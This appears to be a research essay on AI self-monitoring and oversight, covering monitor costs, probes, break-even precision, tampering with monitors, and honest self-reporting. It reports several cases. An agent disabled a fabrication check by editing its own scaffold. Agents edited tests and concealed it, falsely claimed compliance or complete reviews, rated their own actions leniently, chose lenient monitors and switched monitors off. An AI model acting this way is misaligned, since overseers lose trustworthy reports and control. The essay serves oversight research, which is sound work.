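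Reflective calls are slow because the system has to look up the procedure every time, and because a compiler cannot optimize a call if it doesn't know which procedure will run. Marr and colleagues assumed that any one place in a program keeps calling the same few procedures. Their interpreter remembers these in a list called a dispatch chain:

1. When the program first reaches a reflective call, the interpreter looks up the name, say "inc", and stores it with the procedure it finds.
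2. On the next visit, the interpreter compares the new name with the stored one. If they match, it runs the stored procedure without a lookup.
3. If they differ, it tries the next entry. At the end of the chain, it does a full lookup and adds an entry.
4. Once this part of the program has run often enough to be worth compiling, the compiler treats the stored procedures as fixed and merges their code into the program. Only the comparison remains, as a guard.

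With dispatch chains, the compiled code for a reflective call was the same as for a direct one, apart from memory addresses. Marr and colleagues also tested 18 routines from a popular Ruby library for Photoshop files. The routines make up to seven reflective calls of one kind per pixel, and dispatch chains made them 10 to 20 times faster.

Some overhead remained because a program with a metaobject protocol may redefine an operation at any moment, so the compiled code has to keep checking that it hasn't. Marr and colleagues found that these checks slowed 22 benchmark programs that never redefined anything by an average of 3.6% on one implementation and 8.6% on another, with a worst case of 38.2%. A follow-up, *Building Efficient and Highly Run-Time Adaptable Virtual Machines*, reports no overhead on average when programs don't use the reflective features. Both results are for programs that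 have warmed up to full speed, and Marr and colleagues did not measure the extra memory.

Interpretive overhead thus turned out to be an engineering problem. Maes was right that dynamic access reduces efficiency, but with a good compiler the slowdown is typically a few percent. However, a compiler cannot remove useful work at the meta level. If Maes's handler has to walk up a million father nodes to find out whether a graph is circular, it still has to visit every one. Dispatch chains also depend on the meta level repeating the same operation, whereas a monitor has to make a new judgment when it reads a new transcript.

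### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) treats thinking as an action and gives a rule for deciding when it is worth doing. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice of action, minus the loss from the time the computation takes.

Suppose an agent expects action A to be worth 10 and action B to be worth 8, but B is equally likely to be worth 14 or 2. A check that reveals B's true worth would make the agent switch to B half the time, gaining 4, and stay with A the other half, gaining nothing. The expected gain is 2, so the check is worth running only if it costs less than 2. If B could be worth only 9 or 7, the agent would choose A either way, so the check would have no value even though it would reduce the agent's uncertainty.

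By this standard, a monitor whose verdicts never change anybody's actions is worthless however accurate it is.

Calculating the exact value of a check takes a lot of computation, because the agent would have to consider every result the check might give and every further check that each result might prompt. It would then have to decide whether that calculation was worth doing, and so on. Russell and Wefald avoid this regress by using estimates that take little computation. For example, they consider one computation at a time and assume that the agent will act straight after it. Such shortcuts lead to predictable mistakes. If two favorable checks are needed to justify switching to B, neither looks worthwhile by itself, so the agent runs neither.

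### Tokens and delay

A language model that monitors itself has to write its verdict, and generating each token takes time and money. The cheapest version adds few tokens. The models in Theron's experiment wrote two short lines of confidence figures after each step, but those figures were almost no help in locating the errors.

The computation needed to monitor a transcript also depends on how much the monitor reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how this amount grows. If a monitor reads each message once, its total input is no longer than the transcript. If it re-reads everything so far at each check, its total input grows with the square of the number of messages. For 100 messages of 500 tokens each, the first approach reads 50,000 tokens and the second about 2.5 million. Letting the monitor reason before it answers multiplies its output by 10 to 100.

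Developers can reduce the computation needed to read a transcript by storing the results of earlier processing. A self-monitor that answers a question in the same conversation benefits most, because the model has already processed the transcript. OpenAI tested follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. The replies and the new reasoning behind them made the model easier to monitor, especially when its original reasoning was brief. Developers can reserve such questions for cases that need a closer look, much as 3-Lisp reflects only on request.

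Checking everything with a separate model costs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. But the monitor can often be smaller. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screening conversations with separate models used 23.7% more computing.

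### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model acting as judge and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The system can also use the probe's score to determine when to call the judge. In a cascade, it accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and passes uncertain cases to a language model. One of Kramár and colleagues' cascades made fewer serious errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did alone, at about a fiftieth of the price. Other estimates of the saving vary widely, partly because they use different baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a combination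 could match a model judge at a half to a third of the cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adding probes cut computation a hundredfold compared with running a small classifier on all traffic. The errors of the probe and the classifier were also more independent than those of two classifiers, which made the combination less vulnerable to shared flaws.

Very little arithmetic can still cause a noticeable delay. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, attached a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers to Beam, a model with 501 billion. They held back each token until the probe had scored it, and measured the effect with 64 people using the system at once:

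| Setup | Loss of total output | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, four processors | – | 288 ms |
| Probe shares one of the four | 4.8% | 385 ms |
| Probe has a fifth processor | 0.6% | Not compared here |

The 0.6% figure does not account for the fifth processor. If that processor does nothing else, output per processor falls by about 20%, so the shared arrangement is more efficient when an extra tenth of a second is acceptable.

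A probe takes little compute to run, partly because its developers do the compute-intensive reasoning in advance. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million passages, which a language model had labeled by working through a series of policy questions about each one. This resembles compiling reflection away, and it similarly works less well when conditions change. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions like those in its training data, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that judged each passage in a single call. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other general-purpose models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. To cover a different kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons, the developers would need new training data.

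### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also mean giving up some capability. In OpenAI's comparison of model sizes, a small model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a large model of equal ability, but it used more computation in total. With that same computation, the large model could reason for longer and give slightly better answers, though its reasoning would be harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the capability a developer gives up by choosing the small model.

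OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small, but it measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the extra time users would spend waiting for the small model to finish. The overhead may also grow, because a model like Astra can do a good deal of work without writing it down, so a developer who wants a written record has to pay for tokens that the model doesn't need.

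### Break-even precision

A false alarm takes time to investigate and may lead a model to abandon correct work. Whether acting on flags is worthwhile depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Let p be the precision, g the gain from a correct flag and l the loss from a false one. The average effect of acting on a flag is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive when p × (g + l) is greater than l, which gives the break-even precision:

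**p > l / (g + l)**

Theron applied this formula to the experiment in which a low confidence figure, inserted after a step, stood in for a monitor's flag. Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to re-examine its work whenever confidence was low. After a real error, replacing a 95% figure with 10% raised the share of correct final answers from 16.6% to 32.5%, so g is 15.9 points. After a sound step, the same change lowered it from 76.2% to 53.4%, so l is 22.8 points. The break-even precision is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 58.9%. At 50% precision, each flag would lower Llama's share of correct answers by about 3.5 points on average, while at 75% it would raise it by about 6.2.

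| Model, told to re-examine its work | Gain from a correct flag | Loss from a false flag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |

The same monitor could therefore help Phi-4 and harm Mistral. Phi-4's threshold is the least certain, because Theron tested it on only 18 sound solutions and the loss could be due to chance. Llama's threshold is high because Llama responded almost identically to true and false alarms, rechecking its work after 92.3% of flags on real errors and 91.7% of flags on sound steps.

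A monitor's precision depends partly on how common errors are. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of sound ones. If 20% of steps are wrong, two-thirds of its flags are correct, and acting on them helps Llama. If only 5% are wrong, precision drops to about 30%, and acting on its flags makes Llama worse. As a model makes fewer errors, its monitor has to improve too, or acting on the flags will start to do more harm than good.

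Llama's own confidence would make a poor monitor by this measure. It dropped by at least ten points at 8.7% of first errors and at 4.1% of comparable sound steps. If a fifth of steps were wrong, only about 35% of these drops would mark an error. That share would reach 58.9% only if about 40% of steps were wrong. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a self-monitor can require almost no extra computation and still fall far short of being worthwhile.

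False alarms also accumulate. Theron points out that with a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a solution whose first error comes at step six has only a 77.4% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm. At the same rate, an agent that takes 100 sound steps would have a 0.6% chance of finishing without one. Even at one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the agent would be interrupted in about one run in ten. For this reason, Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions that the probe wrongly flagged.

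The formula leaves out the cost of running the monitor, which the developer pays on every step. If a monitor flags a tenth of Llama's steps and is right three times in four, the gain of 6.2 points per flag averages 0.62 points per step checked. Running the monitor is worthwhile only if it costs less per step than that gain is worth.

A developer can lower the break-even precision by responding more mildly to a flag. At its looser setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%). Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the probe catches 900 of those. At the same false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 5,600 harmless sessions, for a precision of about 14%. If every flag ended the session, more than six users would lose their work for each attacker stopped. If a flag only sends the session to a more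 careful judge, a false flag leads to just one extra reading. If the benefit of catching an attacker is 99 times the burden of that reading, the break-even precision is 1%.

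## Can a monitored process alter its own monitor?

A process can alter its monitor if it can write to anything the monitor depends on, such as the monitor's code, the records it reads or the rule that turns its output into action. The two-way causal connection in a reflective system makes this possible, since a program that can change how it runs can also change any checks that run as part of it.

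One of Maes's expert-system examples shows how easily a process could alter its own monitor. The record for John's salary holds the figure and a procedure that runs before anyone changes it. The procedure checks whether the person is allowed to make the change and whether the new figure is reasonable. This protects the salary only if nobody can edit the procedure, which is stored in the same record.

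Maes called reflection a potentially dangerous facility because it moves some control from the programmer to the program, so the program's text is no longer a reliable guide to what it does. She also described a milder problem in which a handler that deals with errors hides them from the programmer. She wanted researchers to learn by experiment which uses of reflection cause harm, and then to design safer, weaker versions.

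### The time bomb in 3-Lisp

3-Lisp's designers ran into this problem while trying to make the language fast. Their method was to let G, the real interpreter underneath the tower, move back down a level whenever only standard code remained. In a draft from August 1983, des Rivières warned that this might be unsafe, because user code that has run at a higher level may have left a "time bomb" there that goes off later. If G has moved down and is treating the higher level as standard, it will miss the change, and the program will behave differently from the tower that G is meant to imitate. He thought it would generally be very difficult to tell when moving down was safe.

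By February 1984 he had a solution for 3-Lisp, which he described in a conference submission. Suppose a user's reflective procedure asks the interpreter to evaluate (+ 2 2) and to print a message once it has the answer. The instruction to print is the code left behind at the higher level.

1. The procedure calls NORMALISE, the standard procedure that every evaluation passes through.
2. G recognizes the call and checks that its arguments are plausible. In des Rivières and Smith's joint draft, they have to be an expression, a well-formed environment and an ordinary continuation. The draft describes reflective procedures used as continuations as dangerous.
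3. G saves the unfinished work, which is to print the message, and moves down to evaluate (+ 2 2) directly.
4. The unfinished work can start only when something returns a result to it. The interpreter's main procedures never do this themselves, because they always pass their results to a continuation. Only other code can return a result, and G always moves up to run such code.
5. G is therefore back at the higher level, with the saved work, before the message is due.

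G only has to ensure that the code left behind cannot start unless G is in the right place to run it. It never has to determine whether that code is harmless. Another version of the program tested whether the unfinished work was "absorbable" before moving down, but the joint draft saves the work without that test.

The solution depends on the standard code staying unchanged. But 3-Lisp also had operations that overwrite structures, and the paper explains the method as if they did not exist. If a program could overwrite the text of NORMALISE, G might still recognize the call and run its built-in equivalent, while the tower would run the altered version. G would then no longer be a correct implementation.

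The language's manuals show how Smith and des Rivières dealt with this. A draft of the *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1983) marks certain procedures as protected, so programs cannot overwrite their definitions or attach their standard names to something else. Programs could tamper with the remaining procedures without toppling the tower, although the draft warns of "unpleasant consequences". The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (1984) leaves the overwriting operation out of its list of primitives but still lets programs give existing names new values. It warns that doing this to any procedure the interpreter needs to run itself would topple the tower. It concludes that these procedures are, for practical purposes, as "wired-in" as the primitives.

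Even a language designed to let programs extend their own interpreter had to stop them from changing its core. Users could inspect the standard code and add to it, but changing it broke the system. This fits Maes's claim that some part of a reflective system has to stay closed to modification.

### Reading without writing

Later languages mostly gave programs only some of 3-Lisp's powers. *Mirrors* (Bracha and Ungar, 2004) distinguishes between examining a program's structure, changing that structure, and changing what the language's own operations mean, which it calls intercession. Intercession is the most serious threat to a monitor, because a program that can redefine what a procedure call does can change how a monitor behaves without editing the monitor's code.

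| Language or tool | Examine structure | Change structure | Change the language's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's built-in reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Java Debug Interface | Yes | Limited | No |
| Strongtalk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smalltalk | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| Self | Yes | Yes | Very limited |
| CLOS, a Lisp object system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor often needs only read access to the process it monitors. Java's built-in reflection, for instance, lets a program list a class's methods but not rewrite them.

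Language designers also have to decide which code gets reflective access. In most object-oriented languages, every object has an operation that returns its class, and the class leads to the rest of the reflective system. Any code that holds a car object can therefore use the car's class to reach that system. Bracha and Ungar recommend removing this operation from ordinary objects. To learn about the car, a program then has to use a separate facility to get a mirror, which is a second object that provides information about the first.

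With mirrors, a system can withhold reflective access. If an application never refers to the facility that supplies mirrors, a developer knows that the application does not use reflection and can leave the facility out. Without mirrors, proving the same thing can require extensive analysis of the whole program. The system can also add or remove the facility while the application runs. Bracha and Ungar mention in passing that this is useful for security, but their main aims were smaller programs and tools that work on remote machines.

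Mirrors also make it easier to put the observer outside the program it observes. Ungar's experimental system Klein has no reflective facility of its own, and programmers debug it from a separate process that exchanges messages with it. The Java Debug Interface can in principle examine the virtual machine (the program that executes Java code) it runs on, but Bracha and Ungar advise against debugging that way. A debugger has to pause parts of the program, and if it pauses a part it needs itself, both can get stuck.

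In Strongtalk, a program edits a copy of the code and then installs all the changes in a single step, so it never runs in a half-changed state. Strongtalk's designers did this for speed and consistency, but the installation step would also be a natural place to check the changes.

One drawback of mirrors is that some operations do not belong clearly to either level. Printing a list, for example, may involve both its class name, which is reflective information, and its contents, which are ordinary data. More importantly for monitoring, mirrors offer a good way to control reading and some kinds of writing, but Bracha and Ungar leave open how a mirror-based system should support intercession, the power that most threatens a monitor.

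### The requirements for a reference monitor

Most of this language design work was meant to prevent accidents and make programs easier to maintain. Computer security researchers had assumed a hostile program a decade before 3-Lisp. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. The panel therefore had to plan for a malicious user who already had legitimate access.

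The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

- **It must be tamperproof.** If a program can alter the monitor, its checks are worthless.
- **The system must always invoke it.** If the system suspends the checks for certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
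- **It must be small enough to analyze and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson shows how a real system on the Honeywell 635 failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the checks were not always in force. Even if the operating system counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Security testers had already broken into it several times.

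The panel thought such break-in tests could reveal flaws but could not establish that a system was secure, because a failed attempt left the system's security unknown. Every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of that operating system is any tool that acts on the agent's behalf with more access than the agent has. The size requirement is harder to apply. When a language model judges transcripts, only the small verified base that delivers the transcript and enforces the verdict can be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, because a model with billions of weights is far too large to analyze completely.

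3-Lisp's solution to the time bomb partly meets the second requirement. G does not inspect the code left behind, but that code cannot run without G. The protected procedures in the 1983 manual address the first requirement.

### Thompson's compiler

Checking a monitor's source code may not be enough, because a compiler has to translate that code into machine instructions. Anderson's panel already wanted developers either to certify their compilers or to check the compilers' output independently.

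Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that secretly adds a back door when it translates the program that checks passwords. When it translates a new copy of the compiler, it adds the code for both behaviors to that copy. Programmers can then delete this code from the compiler's source, and the compiler will still pass it on, so anyone who reads the source code of either program will find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes it safe to rely on untrusted code, and that such hidden code becomes harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

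David A. Wheeler later described a countermeasure in his PhD thesis. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with what the suspect compiler produces from that source. If the compilers are deterministic and the two outputs are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source code, unless the second compiler contains the same hidden change. Like redundant monitors, the method relies on two checks that don't share a flaw.

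Neural networks make the problem harder because a developer can read an agent's prompt and all the code around it and still learn little about what the weights will do. The weights also have no readable source text to compare them with. If a model helps write the code or select the training data for the model that will monitor it, the developer is in much the same position as someone who uses a suspect compiler to build the next compiler.

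### What an AI agent can read and write

Anderson's report represents permissions as an access matrix. Each row stands for a user or program, each column stands for something it might use, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with it. Programs appear as columns too, because one program may be able to stop or change another.

The same method works for an AI agent, which consists of a language model and its scaffold. The scaffold is the ordinary code that passes text to the model, runs its tools and keeps its records. The permissions below are typical, but they depend on how a developer sets up the agent.

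| Part | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent write to it? | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually not | Not in normal use; training changes them | The agent and any self-monitor |
| Context | Yes | It adds text as it works, and can replace earlier text if it summarizes its own history | Its next steps, and any monitor that reads the conversation |
| Memory files | Yes | Yes, since that is their purpose | Later sessions, including later self-checks |
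| Logs | Often | It supplies much of the content, but can edit past entries only if file permissions allow it | Monitors and audits that read the logs |
| Scaffold code | Often, if it is a coding agent | Only if the code is stored where the agent can edit files | What the system records, which monitors run and what happens after a flag |
| Training data | Rarely | Indirectly, if developers train on its transcripts | Future weights |

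A self-monitor is exposed to the agent in more ways than an external monitor is. It shares the agent's weights, and if it runs in the same conversation, it also reads a context that the agent has largely written. An external monitor on another machine has its own weights and instructions, but it may still depend on the agent's logs.

VIGIL, the software layer that proposes repairs to an agent, shows the difference between protecting a monitor and protecting its evidence. It can rewrite only one marked section of the agent's prompt, and it abandons any rewrite that alters even one character of the section that defines the agent's core identity. It proposes changes to the agent's code but never edits the files.

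VIGIL's evidence, however, comes from an event log that the agent produces. In a test with an agent that set reminders, the agent told the user that each reminder had succeeded an average of 97 seconds before the reminder service confirmed it. VIGIL could detect the fault because the log also contained the confirmations. If the log had contained only the agent's messages, it would have shown every reminder as a success.

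The log also affects the agent's future instructions, because VIGIL rewrites part of the prompt based on what it finds there. An error in the log can therefore lead to an unsuitable instruction, which changes what the agent does and logs next. Here the two-way connection runs through a separate program, even though the agent cannot directly access that program's code.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

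*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, describes an agent with write access to its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The 2025 system uses tests instead of proofs:

1. The system picks a coding agent from an archive of earlier versions.
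2. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own code. The weights of the underlying language model stay the same.
3. The system scores the new version on programming tasks.
4. If the new version still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and can produce further versions.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent.

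The researchers also tried to use the system to make agents more honest. Some agents had claimed to have run tests they never ran, so the researchers wrote a check for such fabrications and used it to score new versions. One version received a perfect score without solving the problem. It had changed its own code so that the check no longer received the evidence it needed, even though it had been instructed not to change that part.

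The agent did not have to alter the check itself, so Anderson's first requirement has to cover a monitor's inputs as well as its code. The case also shows that telling an agent not to change something is no substitute for denying it permission to do so. The researchers discovered what had happened because the system kept a history of every modification, which is useful only if the agent cannot edit it.

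This is a single case from one experiment, so it does not show how often self-modifying agents interfere with their monitors. It also does not show that the agent intended to deceive anyone, because a process that tries many changes and favors those with high scores can find a way around a check without intending to deceive. A developer who lets an agent improve its own scaffold should expect some successful versions to exploit what the score does not measure.

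### Training as an indirect route

If developers use a monitor's verdicts to train an agent, the agent may become harder for that monitor to check, even if it cannot write to any part of the monitor. Training on the verdicts changes the agent's weights, which changes what the monitor has to detect.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor flags 90 of the bad runs and none of the good ones. The developer discards the flagged runs and trains the agent to imitate the other 910, of which 10 are bad. If the agent learns to reproduce that mixture exactly, it will misbehave in about 11 of its next 1,000 tasks.

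Misconduct has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%. But if the monitor missed the original 10 cases because it cannot recognize that kind of misconduct, it would now miss all 11. Its catch rate would have dropped from 90% to zero, although nobody has changed the monitor. A developer who still assumes a 90% catch rate would see no flags and conclude that the misconduct is gone.

If the monitor missed those 10 cases by chance, it will still catch about 90% of the remaining misconduct. The damage therefore depends on how many of its misses come from consistent blind spots. In real training, unlike in this example, a model may also generalize from the good runs and stop misbehaving altogether, or it may develop new kinds of misconduct. But the bad outcome can occur in practice. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, misconduct continued while the signs of it faded from the chain of thought.

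When a model monitors itself, training that changes the model also changes the monitor. If a developer rewards the model for runs that its own monitor clears, the model can also earn more reward by judging those runs more leniently. Training the monitor can change the model too, as when training the observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* slightly altered the underlying model.

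Developers can reduce this problem by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only to measure the results, but the separation is rarely complete. If that monitor flags a newly trained model and the developer adjusts the training until the flags stop, the monitor's output has still influenced the weights. This influence is much weaker than if the developer used the output as a reward on every run, but it grows each time the developer repeats the cycle.

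## Do models judge and report their own conduct fairly?

Language models often judge their own actions too leniently. They also often leave misconduct out of their reports, even when their written reasoning describes it.

Classical reflection research never had to treat detecting a fault, judging it and reporting it as separate problems. When Maes's handler finds a circular graph, it prints an error message, because its code does nothing else in that case. A language model often fails to detect its own faults, as the confidence experiments showed, and even when it detects one, it can judge the fault harmless or leave it out of its report.

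### Self-attribution bias

Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. They tested ten models by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared.

In one test, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The project's tests then showed whether the patch worked. GPT-5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated its patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would rank about 1 pair wrongly in a fresh conversation and about 11 in the same reply. The AUROC fell because GPT-5's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

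The researchers also planted comments in code, disguised as instructions from its maintainers, which led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 leaked a confidential document. It sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help.

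A developer could easily miss this bias. Stating "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation barely changes the ratings, so a test that varies only the wording won't reveal it. The bias is strongest for actions that the model actually generated. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a self-monitor on other authors' patches could therefore see near-perfect results, set a threshold based on them, and deploy a monitor that does much worse on its own patches.

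The bias varies by model and task. When the researchers presented essays by other authors as a model's own, three of the ten models rated them less harmful on average and seven rated them more harmful. The tests were short, and only the patch-correctness test had an independent measure of the truth, so the effect on long agent runs is unknown.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents may distort their evaluations, but they do not establish the cause. They point out that the result resembles collusion between a misbehaving model and its monitor, but occurs in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. A developer who rules out scheming could therefore still have a monitor that is biased toward the model it monitors.

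### What a fresh context fixes

The obvious remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for a rating there, which removes the earlier turns that imply the model took it. But the model then can't reuse its stored processing, so developers are tempted to save computation by asking a follow-up question in the original conversation.

Moving the text to a new conversation is only a partial remedy because the model's weights, and any blind spots in them, stay the same. Earlier studies cited by Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to favor their own outputs, and one traced this to a preference for text the model finds predictable. That preference depends on the text, which is the same in the new conversation. The new conversation also contains only what the developer copies into it. If the developer copies a patch without the user's instructions, the monitor cannot tell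 that the patch violates them.

### Recognizing a violation without reporting it

To separate noticing a fault from reporting it, researchers need evidence of both. Ozer and Nti (2026) gathered this evidence in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, using 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Ozer and Nti told the agents that a task would be accepted only when all tests passed, and that they must not change the test file. An honest agent would leave one test failing and explain why.

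Five of the seven models cheated by editing the test file or writing code to satisfy the bad test, in a total of 467 episodes. Two other language models then read each agent's reasoning, code and final report, and the researchers counted a finding only if both agreed.

| Model | Cheating episodes, of 120 | Reasoning recognized the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Recognized but not disclosed |
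|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Gemini and Kimi recognized the conflict every time they cheated, so they differed only in what they reported to the user. Many other reports disclosed only part of the problem, for example by calling the special case a "compatibility value". The other two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in their 120 episodes each, and together they reported the bad test in all but two episodes.

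The researchers designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and one of the two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, assessed its own episodes without being told whose they were. Some of the cheating may also have been a guess about what the user wanted. When the researchers added an instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes.

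A model's answers about how it would behave did not reliably predict what it did. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but then cheated in 86% of the programming episodes.

False reports also occur in office work. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models assignments that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a bill that still lacked a signature. A language model classified the agents' final reports after 178 violations:

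- 60 falsely claimed that the agent had complied.
- 49 described the action without calling it a violation.
- 67 disclosed the violation, often with a justification.
- 2 left it out.

Few of these violations occurred because the agent didn't know the rule. In 87 of the 98 cases where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The sample includes only tasks on which a model broke the rule when pushed to finish and followed it otherwise, so it does not show how often false reports occur in general.

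Agents can also misreport their work without being pressured to. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review a set of files and describe the scope of their review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In those runs, 52.8% of reports claimed a complete review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

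These misleading reports may be careless rather than dishonest. The agent had a record in its context of which files it had opened, but there is no evidence that it consulted that record before writing the report. A careless report misleads the user as much as a lie would, but a developer would fix it differently, for instance by having ordinary code attach a list of the files opened.

### Reporting to a monitor by choice

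Users ask for a final report, but a model can also voluntarily report its own misconduct to a monitor. Golchin and Wetter's models did so in only about 16% of the cases that called for it. To report, a model called a tool that opened a channel to either an AI or a human monitor, and it had to state how serious the misconduct was and why it chose that monitor.

Pressuring the models to report produced more reports but not better ones. When the instructions required at least one tool call, reports rose to about 87% of the number of warranted cases. When the instructions tied the model's evaluation to a call, they rose to 147%. No report in any condition was labeled high severity. Of the 478 reported cases that an external judge rated medium or high, the models labeled 474 low. Their poor judgment of severity therefore undermined their reporting, since a person who sorted these reports by severity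 would have put nearly all of them at the bottom.

Most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one. To find out why, the researchers offered junior, senior and lead human monitors. The models sent most reports to the AI or the junior monitor and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. But a model might also reasonably send a case to a junior reviewer because it has already rated the case as minor.

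The models could also switch a monitor off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs in a condition that rewarded tool use and made the first two calls fail. The stated reasons suggest an attempt to follow instructions rather than resistance to oversight. Of the 294 calls that switched a monitor off in the whole study, 293 came when the instructions required or rewarded a tool call. DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained in one case that this was the simplest way to meet the requirement without falsely claiming misconduct. It also said that nothing was wrong, which is harder to excuse. Among the cases testing for bias in which a model switched a monitor off, the judge rated 80% as medium or high severity.

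All these figures depend on GPT-5's judgments, and the misconduct was mild. Models either followed a planted hint or tailored advice to a personal detail. GPT-5 rated it as severe bias when a model advised a 68-year-old to invest an inheritance conservatively, as many human advisers would. Golchin and Wetter argue that because these models are good at using tools, their low reporting rates show unwillingness. That skill rules out an inability to call the reporting tool, but a model may also fail to report something because it doesn't classify it as misconduct.

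### Why honesty differs between versions

A model's record of honest reporting may not carry over to the next version. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 versions of six model families on the contradictory programming tasks. Agents mentioned the conflict less often when they cheated, which is when the user most needed to know about it. After correcting for reports that the keyword search had missed, the paper estimates that agents mentioned it in about 83% of honest episodes and 51% of cheating ones (95% confidence interval for the latter, 38% to 65%).

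Among recent versions, GPT-6.1 Sol and all three Claude 5.5 models never cheated, and they mentioned the conflict in 87% to 100% of episodes even by the uncorrected count. But Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned the conflict less often than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had reliably disclosed its cheating in Ozer and Nti's study. The uncorrected rate fell from 67% to 17%, while the newer model cheated about as often.

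Training is one possible explanation. Developers usually reward a model for solving a task, and that reward does not depend on whether the model admits a failure. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports training the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, each time starting from a version that already admitted failures. Across the 20 runs, the model solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures.

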